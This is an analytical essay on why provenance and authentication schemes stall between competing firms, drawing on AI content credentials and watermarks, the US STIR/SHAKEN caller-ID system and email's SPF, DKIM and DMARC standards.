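# Why provenance and verification schemes stall between competing firms

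## How a verification scheme works and what it asks of competitors

Provenance is information about where a message, file or request came from and what happened to it on the way. A verification scheme lets the recipient check that information. Telephone companies sign caller ID, mail providers authenticate email, and camera makers and AI companies attach signed records or hidden marks to pictures and video. Engineers are now designing similar proofs for AI agents, programs that browse and buy on a person's behalf, so that websites can confirm who operates them. These proofs usually pass through several companies, many of them competitors, before anyone reads them.

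In October 2025, The Washington Post tested whether social platforms preserve a video's provenance record (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). The paper made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that the file carried Content Credentials, which are signed metadata about a file's origin and edits. The record included the words "Issued by OpenAI". The paper then posted the clip to eight large social platforms on their default settings. All eight stripped the record. Only YouTube gave any notice that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to open.

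In spring 2026 the online publication Indicator posted more than 200 AI-made images and videos to five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67% of the items, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105. Every platform except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit the previous October, when the five together correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts. Google, Meta and Microsoft own platforms in the test, and all three sat with OpenAI on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which oversees the standard. Google and Meta also offer their own image and video generators, so they may have had little wish to display a rival's proof of origin, but other explanations fit too. Indicator also found that Meta did not seem to be attaching Content Credentials to its own generator's output, which is hard to explain as obstruction of a competitor.

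Rivalry is one possible reason schemes like this stall between competing firms, but cost, old equipment, security worries or lack of demand may explain more.

### Who signs, who carries, who checks

In a verification scheme, a signer attaches the proof, a carrier passes it on, and a verifier checks it. In the Post's test, OpenAI was the signer, and each platform was both the carrier and the would-be verifier.

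Signing costs money for keys, certificates and software, and it can drive customers away. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) argue in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* that an AI company that marks its output before its competitors do risks losing users to whoever offers unmarked alternatives. Signing can also bring benefits. A Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), *Media Integrity and Authentication*, points out that signed provenance can protect authors from impersonation. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) suggests that businesses buying AI services will welcome watermarks as a way to gauge how much they use what they pay for. Good publicity is easier to get, and Nemecek and colleagues argue that companies can gain it without disclosing enough for anyone to check their claims.

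The carrier has the least attractive job. Social platforms routinely re-encode uploads, and preserving a signed record through that step means changing software that already works. Few users would notice whether a platform had done this, because a file that has lost its record looks just like one that never had one. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a Content Credentials record is evidence when present, but its absence is not evidence either way.

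A verifier has to maintain the checking software, decide which signers to trust, make room on the screen for the result and answer complaints when a label is wrong. Its benefit depends on who would otherwise bear the loss. A bank that checks the origin of a call saves itself the cost of a fraud, while a video platform that checks a clip mostly protects its viewers, who don't pay for the service.

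### Signatures, certificates and trust lists

A digital signature uses two mathematically related keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a file, software computes a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters one bit of the file, and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. The verifier recomputes the hash from the file it received and uses the public key to test whether the hash and signature match. If the algorithm is sound, a match means that someone holding the private key signed exactly this file.

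The verifier also needs to know whose key it is. A certificate establishes this by attestation, a signed statement in which one party vouches for a fact. An issuer, also called a certification authority, vouches that a given public key belongs to a given company. The verifier must then check the issuer's signature, perhaps with a key that another issuer has certified, and so on until it reaches a key it already holds. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) traces such a chain through the security extension to the Domain Name System, the Internet's directory of names. The user's software comes with the public key of the root, the top of the directory. The root signs the key for com, com signs the key for example.com, and example.com signs the record that gives its web server's address. If example.com has not signed its records, the valid signatures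 above it do not protect that address.

Most verifiers start from more than one such key. They keep a trust list of the certificate issuers or signers they accept. A mathematically valid signature can still fail because the verifier does not list its issuer. The list matters commercially because whoever edits a widely used one decides whose proofs count, including those of competitors. The list also needs upkeep. Young and colleagues want its keepers to revise it after security incidents, and want certificates to reflect how much security each camera or program offers.

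*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that a valid signature shows that the protected statement has not changed since signing, but cannot reveal events that nobody recorded or establish that the scene itself is true. Even when the chain is unbroken, the recipient still has to decide whether to believe the signer, because a dishonest signer can sign a false statement. This is another reason the membership of trust lists matters.

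### Watermarks and the secret key

A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content. An encoder slightly changes the pixels or sound or, in text, favors some plausible next words over others, and a matching detector checks for the pattern. Because the pattern is part of the content, it can survive a screenshot that would discard attached metadata. It holds much less information than metadata, often little more than an identifier that leads to a fuller record kept elsewhere. Durability varies by medium. Nemecek and colleagues ran a small test with five outputs in each of four media. In text and audio, the detectors found the watermark in 9 of 10 original items but in only 1 of 20 items altered by ordinary changes such as paraphrasing or a different playback speed. In images and video, they found it in all 10 originals and in 19 of 20 altered items.

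For competitors, the larger difference between signatures and watermarks is who can check them. Signatures allow public verification, which means anyone with the published key can check them, so the Post could read OpenAI's record without asking OpenAI. Most watermarks allow only secret-key detection, which requires the secret key or the help of someone who holds it. Companies guard that key because it could help an outsider forge or remove the mark, so outsiders must send the item to the issuer's own detector. *DHMark* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) observes that this means trusting the issuer's answer and possibly exposing the material. A rival must also worry that the issuer can see what it checks or cut off its access.

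A detector can be widely available without providing public verification in this sense. Young and colleagues describe a restricted detector, which falls between one for employees only and one open to all. Its owner licenses it to chosen parties such as journalists or social media platforms. OpenAI went further in May 2026 with a web page where people can upload an image and learn whether it carries the company's signals. At launch the page covered only OpenAI's own content, and a result of no signals was inconclusive. Anyone can use the page, but checking for the watermark still depends on a detector that OpenAI controls.

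*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme that embeds a publicly verifiable signature in the text itself, so the detector contains no secret. According to Fu and colleagues, schemes of this type often have to recover a long string exactly, which a few edits can prevent. They add that if the public detection rule also lets anyone compose text that passes, the watermark no longer shows who issued the text.

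### What a chain of companies does to a proof

Suppose a proof must pass through k parties, and each keeps it intact with probability p, given that it arrived intact. The proof then survives the whole journey with probability p^k. For four parties at 0.9 each, this is 0.9^4, or about 0.66, so about a third of genuine proofs are lost. For 90% of proofs to survive, each of the four would need to reach about 0.974. When the parties' probabilities differ, the overall probability is their product, so a single party at zero, like the platforms in the Post's test, brings it to zero.

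Each company also has less reason to improve because its gain depends on the other parties. If the other three are at 0.9, a carrier that moves from 0.9 to perfect preservation adds about 7 percentage points to the survival rate. If one of the others strips everything, the same improvement adds nothing.

Lost proofs also make missing proofs useless as a warning. If one message in a thousand is forged, every honest sender signs, and just over a third of the signatures are lost on the way, as in the four-party chain, then about one in 345 of the messages that arrive without proof is a forgery. A verifier that rejected them all would turn away about 344 honest messages for each forgery it stopped. Trammell (2018), in *Optional Security Is Not An Option*, cites this base-rate problem and uncertain incentives as reasons optional security protocols have proven difficult to deploy. Ozment and Schechter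 describe a similar problem when adoption is partial. A recipient who cannot tell whether a sender normally signs must either accept unsigned messages, which gives up the main benefit of the scheme, or refuse them and lose contact with everyone who has not joined.

### When joining pays

A firm joins a verification scheme only if enough other firms take part. In a toy example with illustrative numbers, joining costs a firm 2 and brings it a gain of 5s, where s is the share of other firms that take part. The gain covers the cost once s reaches 0.4. Below that threshold each firm does better to wait, even though every firm would come out 3 ahead if all of them joined. If joining also helps the firm's rivals, at a further cost to the firm of 1, the threshold rises to 0.6, and a firm that would have joined with half the others taking part now stays out.

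A stalled scheme is not in itself evidence that competitors are blocking one another, because the threshold exists even without rivalry. Its height depends heavily on how much the earliest participants benefit. Ozment and Schechter's model of security protocols has this structure, and they prefer a benefit curve that rises quickly and then flattens. If full participation is still worth 5, their formula puts the two thresholds at roughly 0.04 and 0.13.

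SSH, a protocol for controlling a distant computer securely, spread easily because an organisation could install it on its own machines and get nearly the full benefit at once, whatever anyone else did. HTTPS, the secure version of the web's protocol, needed pressure from gatekeepers, companies that handle so much traffic that others must meet their conditions. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to adopt it. Merchants and financial institutions complied, but as of 2006 there were still fewer than 300,000 server certificates, compared with 40 million registered names under .com alone.

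Economists had described two decades earlier how such stalls can happen without ill will. Farrell and Saloner found in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) that an industry can stay trapped in an inferior standard if its firms are unsure about one another, though not if they have identical preferences and complete information. In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), they added that early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the costs of incompatibility when the transition is gradual.

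Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, model competing firms whose products are worth more to each buyer when more people use compatible ones. Firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even where society would gain from it, while small firms tend to favour it. Suppose a shared standard costs each of two firms 2 and, before that cost, raises the smaller firm's profit by 6 and the larger one's by 1. Together they would gain 7 and spend 4, but the larger firm will refuse unless the smaller one compensates it. Even with compensation, firms may reject a standard that would benefit society, because part of the benefit goes to buyers.

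Much depends on whether one firm can act alone. Katz and Shapiro contrast a joint standard, which any participant can veto, with an adapter, which a single firm can build. In the 1960s, for example, Honeywell wrote a program that let its mainframes run software made for IBM's. Reading a competitor's public signatures is like building an adapter because the competitor need not agree, but a competitor with a secret-key watermark can veto access by withholding the key. The model fits imperfectly because it assumes that buyers care about compatibility, and probably few people choose a video generator because other companies can read its marks. If buyers are indifferent, a large firm has little to gain or lose by sharing.

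### Five explanations for a stall

The extra cost of 1 in the toy example represents rivals' refusal to share. If that refusal is the main reason schemes stall, we would expect a company to treat its own proofs better than its competitors' proofs, large firms to resist while small ones ask to join, and the resistance to continue even if the technical cost falls.

Alternatively, the firm that does the work may pay 2 while its customers or the public collect most of the 5. If the firm's own share is less than 2, it will not join, however many others do. It will neglect all proofs, including its own, until a law, a customer or a gatekeeper changes its costs or benefits. Ozment and Schechter note that those who gain could in principle pay firms that would lose by joining to do so, but that this is difficult to arrange when the gains are spread thinly over many users.

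Provenance data is sometimes lost because the equipment cannot preserve it. Nemecek and colleagues report that industry made a version of this argument at hearings on a California provenance bill, saying that the data "may degrade or be lost for benign technical reasons". The argument is convenient for a company that would rather not do the work, but it can be checked. If the cause is technical, losses should cluster at particular machines or file conversions, regardless of who owns them or whose name is in the record, and should shrink as companies replace the equipment.

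Openness may also weaken security. A company with this concern would withhold its detector from outsiders that pose no commercial threat, such as universities, as well as from rivals, and would be more willing to share it once a design or an access rule removed the danger. The concern is real for watermarks, and Young and colleagues call for additional safeguards before anyone makes a watermark detector public. But a company can also cite security when its motive is commercial. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which motive applies unless the company gives some parties access and refuses others who pose no greater risk.

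Finally, users may not value the result. Here too the benefit of 5 shrinks, but no outsider gains what the firm loses, so there is nobody to charge for it. HTTPS gives some support to this explanation. In 2006 users had to notice for themselves whether the protection was on, and Ozment and Schechter judged that most could not. Research by Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage, cited by The Washington Post, points the other way, since it found that labelling AI content effectively informed people that it was fake. However, a label can work on those who see it without giving anyone a reason to prefer the platform that shows it.

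## Caller ID: signed calls that lose their signatures between carriers

A ringing phone shows whatever number the caller's equipment supplied. A business may lawfully show its main number on calls from any desk, but fraudsters can also display a bank's number, which is called spoofing. STIR/SHAKEN is the US system for signing caller ID so that the recipient's carrier can check whether anyone vouches for the caller's right to use the number. STIR (Secure Telephone Identity Revisited) is a set of Internet protocols, and SHAKEN specifies how carriers apply them.

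In the TRACED Act of 2019, Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, to make carriers deploy the call-signing system. The deadline was June 30, 2021, with extensions for undue hardship and for networks that do not run on Internet Protocol, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). The general extension for small carriers ended in 2023. Most of the industry has therefore had to join, which should have stopped firms from waiting for one another. But only 54.8% of calls still had a signature when they reached the recipient's carrier, a record high, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026).

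### One call from end to end

Suppose a dental clinic phones a patient who uses a different carrier. The clinic's carrier, called the originating carrier, creates a short record called a PASSporT. The record contains the number the clinic wants to show, the carrier's name, and a grade for how much the carrier knows about the clinic and that number. The carrier signs the record with its private key and sends it in the message that sets up the call, along with the address where other carriers can find the public key.

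One or more intermediate carriers then relay the call. FCC rules require them to pass the record on unless they have to remove it to complete the call or reasonably believe it threatens their network. The patient's carrier, called the terminating carrier, fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can feed the result into analytics software that helps it decide whether to let the phone ring, block the call or show a spam warning.

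The grade is the attestation level. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a long set of proposals issued that May, gives the three levels as follows:

- **A (full):** the carrier put the call onto the IP network, can identify its customer, and has verified that the customer is entitled to the number.
- **B (partial):** the carrier put the call onto the IP network and can identify its customer, but has not verified the number.
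- **C (gateway):** the carrier has no relationship with the caller, for example because the call came from abroad, or it cannot meet the conditions for A or B.

Only an A tells the recipient's carrier that somebody has ruled out spoofing. Plenty of honest calls get a B or a C.

An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority, sets the policies for certificates and selected the company iconectiv to administer them. The company gives each eligible carrier a credential, the Service Provider Code token, and keeps the list of approved certificate issuers, which had 11 names in April 2026. The carrier presents its token to one of those issuers and receives a certificate, which it must renew periodically. To qualify for the token, a carrier needs a revenue form on file with the FCC, a company number, and an entry in the Robocall Mitigation Database, a public register where carriers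 describe what they do to stop illegal calls. The FCC notes that none of this involves checking whether the carrier is a legitimate business.

### How many signatures arrive

Most of the regular figures come from TNS, which sells call analytics to carriers, and TransNexus, which sells software for signing and checking calls.

TNS (2026) found signatures on 85% of calls between seven large carriers in 2025 (AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Lumen, T-Mobile, UScellular and Verizon), and 93% of those signed calls had an A-level attestation. Only 17.5% of calls between smaller carriers had signatures. In its report on the first half of 2026, TNS (2026) put the large carriers at about 85% again and the others at around 20%. The large carriers seem to have reached a plateau, since TNS (2024) had already reported 85% for 2023.

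TransNexus instead measures the share of all calls that still carry a signature when they reach its customers. That share fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025. It then recovered to about 45.5% in May 2026 and 48.8% in June, the highest in 20 months according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from June 2026* (2026). In July it passed 54%.

The two sets of figures are compatible. TNS sorts calls by the kind of carrier at each end, while TransNexus combines all the calls that arrive, regardless of route. If 46% of calls had the large carriers' rate of 85% and the rest had the small carriers' rate of 17.5%, the overall share would be about 48.6%, close to TransNexus' figure for June. This is only an illustration, because neither TNS rate covers calls between a large carrier and a small one.

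Some of the recent rise may come from a change in the sample. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* drew on "well over a hundred" carriers, and the 2026 editions draw on hundreds. Still, the rise weakens one argument in the FCC's May proposals, which cited the fall to 38% as a sign that the problem might be getting worse.

Neither company can tell from these figures whether an unsigned call lost its signature or never had one. Tracebacks, which follow a suspect call from carrier to carrier back to its source, offer a hint. ZipDX, a conferencing company that also studies illegal calls, told the FCC that the originating carrier had signed the call in about 65% of tracebacks. Suspect calls are not typical, but the figure suggests that many calls start out unsigned.

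Both companies gain if carriers and regulators think the gap is large. TNS launched a service for moving small carriers to IP a month before it published its 2025 figures, and it recommended that service when announcing the figures. I would worry more about this if the gap were small or only one company had found it.

### Where the signature disappears

The older telephone network runs on time-division multiplexing (TDM), which gives each call its own slot on a circuit. Its signalling has no field for a PASSporT, so when a call crosses from an IP network to a TDM link, the equipment passes on the phone numbers and drops the signature. A later return to IP does not restore it. A single TDM link in the middle of the route is therefore enough to lose the signature, even if the carriers at both ends use IP. The first intermediate carrier must sign an unsigned call that comes straight from the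 originating carrier, but it can only give a C-level attestation, and the next TDM link removes that signature too.

The TRACED Act extends the deadline for non-IP equipment until a protocol for authenticating calls on it is developed and reasonably available. Until then, the Act does not require a small carrier with a working TDM switch to replace it. The carrier would also see little of the benefit of replacing it, because the people who avoid a fraud are often other carriers' customers. Law360's *Rural Telecom Providers Worried Over IP Transition Costs* reports that rural carriers told the FCC they support an all-IP network but should not bear a disproportionate share of the cost while larger carriers benefit. TNS also says the costs were once prohibitive for small carriers, but that hosted services like its own are making the move easier.

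Two carriers with new IP switches still have to agree to exchange calls in IP, including where their networks will meet and who pays to bring calls to that point. Until they do, their calls keep crossing the old link. In 2023 TNS partly blamed difficulties with IP interconnection for reducing signed traffic from the top carriers to smaller ones. That year only 17% of calls from the seven large carriers to smaller carriers arrived with a signature. The FCC opened a proceeding on IP interconnection in 2025.

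Another option is to send the signature by a separate route. The carrier on the near side of the old link posts the PASSporT to a server on the Internet while the call crosses the link as usual. The carrier on the far side uses the calling and called numbers to retrieve it, then checks it. In April 2025 the FCC proposed requiring carriers to adopt some way of authenticating non-IP calls, and that proceeding was still pending in May 2026. A separate route spares a carrier the price of a new switch, but it works only if the carriers on both sides take part, and they must spend money on equipment that the FCC wants them to retire. ATIS, the industry body that publishes the SHAKEN standards, warned that the existence of a standard does not show that a mandate based on it would be workable.

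ZipDX has suggested a more modest step: a carrier that accepts an unsigned call would sign it and record which company handed it over and whether it came by TDM or IP. This would help investigators trace the call, though it would not show that the caller has a right to the number.

### Rivalry, cost and concealment

Old equipment and the cost of replacing it explain the missing signatures much better than rivalry does. If rivalry were the main cause, the losses should be worst between the closest competitors, but the TNS figures show the reverse. AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon compete for the same mobile subscribers, and they belong to the group that exchanges 85% of its calls with signatures. Many small carriers serve separate rural areas and hardly compete with one another, yet fewer than one in five calls between small carriers had a signature in 2025.

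Rivalry could still play a part in interconnection. A large carrier loses little when a small competitor's calls arrive unsigned, while the small carrier's customers may find that people stop answering their calls, so the large carrier can hold out for better terms. The 17% figure for 2023 fits that explanation, but it fits equally well if the small carriers had no IP equipment to receive the calls. Counting the pairs of carriers that both have IP equipment but still exchange calls over TDM would help to separate the two explanations.

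Some carriers may want the signature to disappear. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025* (2025) raises the suspicion that some signers deliberately route calls over non-IP links to hide their identity. The debt collectors' trade association ACA International and other groups made a similar allegation to the FCC about scam calls. Deliberate routing is hard to prove because ordinary routing software that picks the cheapest path, regardless of technology, can also cause the signature to be lost.

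### Signers who depend on the callers they vouch for

A signature that reaches the receiving carrier is only as reliable as the signer's judgement, and the signer has a financial interest in the call. Numeracle, which verifies the identities of business callers, told the FCC that originating carriers are "compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity." Numeracle would profit if others took over the vetting, but its description of the incentive is hard to dispute. A carrier that turns away a doubtful customer loses the revenue, perhaps to a less careful competitor. If it accepts the customer and signs the calls at level A, the people who answer them bear any losses from fraud.

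Carriers use attestation levels when deciding which calls to block or label, so callers have good reason to look for a provider that grants high levels easily. Convo, which provides video relay calls for deaf people, complained when its voice carrier planned to sign its users' calls at level C, because other carriers might block them or mark them as spam. Competition therefore does some harm by rewarding lax vetting, but this harm has little to do with carriers refusing their rivals' signatures.

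The technical standard lets each carrier decide what counts as a legitimate right to use a number. Its designers expected signers to stay honest to protect their reputations, because terminating carriers would learn whose attestations to distrust. But this works only if carriers further along the route act on what they learn, and they also earn money from traffic. The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC that carriers kept transmitting calls from a company called SK Teleco after numerous tracebacks had alerted them to its scam robocalls.

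Some wrong attestations come from missing information rather than greed. A business may get its numbers from one carrier and place its calls through another, which cannot see who assigned the numbers. Or it may buy service from a reseller, so that the carrier signing the call knows only the reseller. A carrier can easily give an A attestation anyway. Lingo Telecom gave one to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that used an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice, and the FCC found that it had relied only on its customer's assurance about the numbers.

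The FCC's May document is inconsistent about the cause of improper attestations. One paragraph calls the lack of specific rules the "primary cause", and the next calls the presence of bad carriers the "main driver". Clearer rules would help a carrier that is confused but do little about one that profits from ignoring the problem. ZipDX's data fit the second explanation better, at least for illegal calls, since 25 carriers accounted for 80% of those it analysed, and confusion would probably have spread them across more carriers. But careless signing extends beyond a few bad carriers. TNS found that in the first half of 2025 certain top carriers gave an A attestation to around 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while other carriers gave one to 57%.

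### What a valid signature is worth

A call's attestation level gives some indication of whether it is a robocall. In August 2026, TransNexus classed 1.6% of A-level calls as robocalls, against 3.8% at level B and 7.8% at level C. But A-level calls are far more common. These rates, combined with the share of calls at each level, imply that about 39% of the robocalls signed at A, B or C had an A.

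Recipients learn least from the attestation levels on calls from the worst signers. TransNexus ranks signers by the percentage of their signed calls that are robocalls. According to its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026), the ten with the highest percentages gave an A to 98.6% of their calls. In August the figure dropped to 71%, and most of the remaining calls got a C.

A carrier that gives a call an A vouches for the number but not for the purpose of the call, so a fraudster who rents a real number can properly receive one. Numeracle's figure that 48% of illegal calls have an A may therefore include many correct attestations. Spoofed calls provide clearer evidence of false attestation, because an A on a spoofed call is normally wrong. TNS reports that 17% of confirmed spoofed calls had an A in the first half of 2026. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that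 illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found an A or a B on more than half. The Bs could be accurate, since a carrier that gives a B does not vouch for the number.

The same distinction affects how to judge STIR/SHAKEN as a whole, which the FCC reviews for effectiveness every three years. Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025) reports that, for the second review, the agency asked whether to widen its test to cover the effect on illegally spoofed calls or on all illegal robocalls. A scam call from a properly rented number would count against STIR/SHAKEN only on the second measure. In its 2025 report on that review, the FCC acknowledged the problem of improper attestations and linked them to mistakes in blocking and labelling.

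Even a false attestation helps investigators, because the signature identifies the company that made it. They can start with that company instead of tracing the call back through every carrier on the route. The benefit depends on somebody punishing the signer, and the Governance Authority has seldom done so. It told FCC staff that, on its own initiative, it had permanently revoked credentials only from carriers that failed to pay fees or to supply the revenue data used to calculate those fees. It had also revoked some credentials after FCC enforcement actions, and it said that other carriers had corrected their violations. As far as the FCC knows, the Authority has never suspended or removed a certificate issuer, as browser makers have done on the web.

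### The FCC's 2026 proposals

In May 2026 the FCC proposed to make carriers responsible for the companies that send them calls, known as upstream providers. A carrier must already take reasonable steps to ensure that an upstream provider is not sending a high volume of illegal calls, but it can choose its own methods. Under the proposal, it would have to collect specified information, including a real business address, the names of anyone owning 10% or more, and any investigations in the past five years, then verify it. The carrier would also have to monitor the traffic and refuse or end service when the upstream provider is likely to be a source of illegal calls. The FCC considers this more practical than equally strict checks on every customer. Its database listed 10,872 providers in April 2026, while the country had 471 million retail telephone connections.

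This duty directly addresses the incentive problem, since a carrier could face penalties for accepting the money. It also gives carriers a legitimate-sounding reason to refuse a competitor's traffic. The FCC recognized this risk and asked whether it needs a liability standard for carriers that abuse the duty for anticompetitive ends.

Other proposals would write levels A, B and C into the FCC's own rules and specify how a carrier may establish a customer's right to a number. The carrier must either have assigned the number itself or receive a delegate certificate from the customer, in which the company that assigned the number vouches for the customer's use of it. Resellers would choose the attestation level for their own customers, and the originating carrier would sign accordingly. The reseller knows the caller, but the caller also pays the reseller. The FCC asks whether an originating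 carrier should have to sign at level A when it has no knowledge of its own. The Governance Authority would have to vet applicants more thoroughly, act on information from tracebacks and report to the FCC every quarter.

The FCC would forbid carriers from deliberately routing a call over a non-IP link when they could use one that preserves the signature. Intermediate and terminating carriers would have to block unsigned calls that reach them over IP, with exceptions for public safety calls and for gateways that receive calls from abroad. Intermediate carriers would also have to sign calls that arrive over non-IP links before passing them on over IP. A dishonest carrier could evade the blocking rule by giving up its IP connections and sending everything over non-IP (TDM) links, where the rule does not apply. The FCC raises this possibility and asks how to prevent it. The ban on deliberate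 routing might not help, since a carrier with no IP connection has no route that preserves the signature.

Several objections were already on file when the proposals came out. The Satellite Industry Association opposed ending small satellite carriers' extension, which only nine companies have claimed. Relay services for people with hearing or speech disabilities said they cannot obtain the credential needed to sign calls, because the eligibility rules do not fit their business. INCOMPAS, a trade association, had argued in 2023 that many providers might face a similar obstacle. The FCC believes resellers can qualify but has asked for evidence. Numeracle's objection is more fundamental. It doubts that originating carriers can be trusted to vet their customers, even under specific rules.

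The May measures were still proposals on July 22, 2026, when the FCC proposed further changes to keep bad carriers out of its database. Meanwhile, it has used its existing powers. Carriers may accept calls directly only from companies listed in the database, so removal cuts a company off from US networks. On September 2 the FCC (2026) removed 14 companies and gave other carriers two days to start blocking them. In November it blocked eight more for failing to answer traceback requests, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026). On November 19 it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers, to curb both scam calls and espionage, according to Phillips's *Fed up with robocalls?* (2026).

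Twenty-two companies are a tiny fraction of a database with more than 11,000 filings. If ZipDX is right that a few dozen carriers account for most illegal calls, removing that many could still make a difference, provided the FCC picks the right companies and their owners cannot register again under another name.

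## Email: how large mailbox providers made senders authenticate

Email has the same weakness as caller ID, because senders fill in the From line themselves and the basic mail protocol doesn't check it. Mailbox providers now rely on three standards. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lists the servers that may send mail for a domain, and DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a signature. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) ties both to the From line and lets domain owners state how receivers should treat mail that fails. Competing companies had agreed on DMARC by 2012, but many senders did not use it until the largest mailbox providers began to penalise them in 2024.

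### One forged message

Suppose a fraudster wants to send a message that seems to come from billing@bank.example. The fraudster owns the domain parcels.example and rents a mail server. An email has two sender addresses. The fraudster puts the bank's address in the From line, which readers see. The fraudster then uses an address at parcels.example as the return address, which servers use to report failed deliveries and readers rarely see.

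To check SPF, the receiving provider looks up the record for the domain in the return address and sees whether it lists the delivering server as permitted. The fraudster has listed the rented server, so the message passes. To check DKIM, the provider reads which domain signed the message, fetches that domain's public key and checks the signature. The fraudster signed as parcels.example, so the message passes again. Both results are correct, but neither check tests whether the message came from the bank.

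DMARC adds a requirement called alignment, under which a domain that passed SPF or DKIM must match the domain in the From line. Strict alignment requires the two to be identical, while relaxed alignment requires only that they belong to the same organisation, so news.bank.example matches bank.example. Nearly all domain owners find the relaxed version sufficient, according to the current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026). The forged message fails because parcels.example does not match bank.example under either version.

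The provider then reads the policy that the bank has published at _dmarc.bank.example. The bank can choose one of three:

- **None:** the bank expresses no preference, so the message gets whatever treatment the provider would have given it anyway.
- **Quarantine:** the bank considers the message suspicious, and the provider will usually put it in the spam folder.
- **Reject:** the bank considers the failure a clear sign that the use of its domain is not valid, and the provider can refuse the message outright.

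The policy is only a request, so a provider may deliver the message anyway. Many providers send domain owners regular reports on the mail that used their domain. The reports help owners spot forgers and find their own systems that fail to authenticate.

All these records are in the public Domain Name System. Gmail can check a message from a Yahoo address by looking up Yahoo's records, as it does for any domain, without a contract or a secret key. Herr and Levine explain that DMARC's designers wanted to avoid prior agreements between senders and receivers because the system had to work across the Internet. Providers also don't need a trust list, because whoever controls a domain publishes its key. Yahoo could stop Gmail from checking its mail only by withdrawing the records from everyone.

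### What a pass leaves open

A DMARC pass means that the owner of the domain in the From line authorised its use, not that the message is honest. Our fraudster could register bank-billing.example, publish correct records for it and pass every check. The fraudster could also keep parcels.example and set the display name, which many mail programs show more prominently than the address, to "Example Bank". DMARC also does not validate the part of the address before the @ sign, so it cannot confirm which person at the bank wrote the message. An A-level attestation has much the same limitation when a scammer calls from a properly rented number.

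Mail can also pass SPF when the domain's owner never meant to authorize the sender. Herr and Levine report that many owners have published SPF records covering very large ranges of servers, because receivers used to enforce SPF laxly. Someone who can send from one of those servers may pass the check for the owner's domain. The working group that revised DMARC considered dropping SPF from it but could not agree.

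Passing authentication still helps with filtering. If a provider knows which mail really comes from a domain, it can judge the domain by that mail and not by forgeries.

### Why rivals designed it and senders held back

PayPal was a frequent target of phishing, fraud that uses forged messages to obtain passwords and account details. In 2007 it arranged for Yahoo to block mail that appeared to come from PayPal but lacked valid authentication, and Gmail later joined. The arrangement worked, but it required a private deal with each provider. For 1,000 senders and 20 providers, that would mean 20,000 deals. With a public standard, they would need 1,000 published policies and 20 systems to read them.

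In January 2012, a group that included PayPal, Google, Yahoo, Microsoft, AOL, Facebook and Bank of America presented DMARC as that public standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the Internet's technical standards, took it up later. According to an earlier charter in the IETF's *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting & Conformance (dmarc)*, the original specification came out as an independent submission, and a working group revised it from 2014 to 2025.

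The mailbox providers had little reason to obstruct one another. Each gained by keeping forgeries away from its own users, whatever its competitors did, and Gmail did not lose customers to Yahoo by recognising a genuine Yahoo message. Companies that were often impersonated, such as PayPal, gained too.

Most other domain owners had less to gain and could lose their own mail. A company's invoices may come from an accounting service, its newsletters from a marketing firm and its support replies from a third supplier. Mail from each of them has to authenticate in the company's name. Herr and Levine tell owners to fix every legitimate source before they adopt quarantine or reject, and warn that it may take many months of reports to be sure they have. If the company misses one, customers may not get their invoices, while the harm from doing nothing falls largely on the people who receive forged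 mail. Many owners therefore published no policy, or chose "none" and kept it.

Even SPF, which is older and simpler, was far from universal. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) reports that a scan made before the 2024 rules found SPF records on 56.5% of 12 million domains. Fear of losing mail cannot fully explain this, because a domain that handles no email can safely publish a record that forbids all sending in its name. Only 10.4% of domains not set up to receive mail had any SPF record, and about half of those records forbade all sending. Owners without a record may not have known about SPF, or may have seen no benefit in it.

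### How Yahoo broke other people's mailing lists

A reject policy suits a bank that sends statements directly to its customers. In early April 2014 Yahoo applied one to yahoo.com, the domain its users had for personal mail. *Yahoo addresses a security problem by breaking every mailing list* (2014), by John Levine, an engineer who later co-edited the revised standard, describes how the change disrupted mailing lists.

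A mailing list receives a message from one member and sends a copy to all the others. It puts its own domain in the return address to collect delivery failures, so any SPF pass belongs to the list's domain. It also tends to add a tag to the subject or a footer to the text, and either change breaks the author's DKIM signature. A genuine message from a Yahoo user therefore fails DMARC when it comes through a list, and under the new policy receivers refused it.

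Levine noticed Yahoo's policy when a member of his church's mailing list posted from a yahoo.com address and Gmail, Hotmail, Comcast and Yahoo itself refused the message. List software often treats repeated refusals as a sign that an address is dead and unsubscribes it, so members with Gmail or Hotmail accounts risked being dropped because a Yahoo user had posted. Levine's lists carried no spam and used every recommended form of authentication, but the providers still refused the message, even though DMARC's defenders had argued that large providers would recognise mailing lists and make allowances. AOL adopted the same policy later that month.

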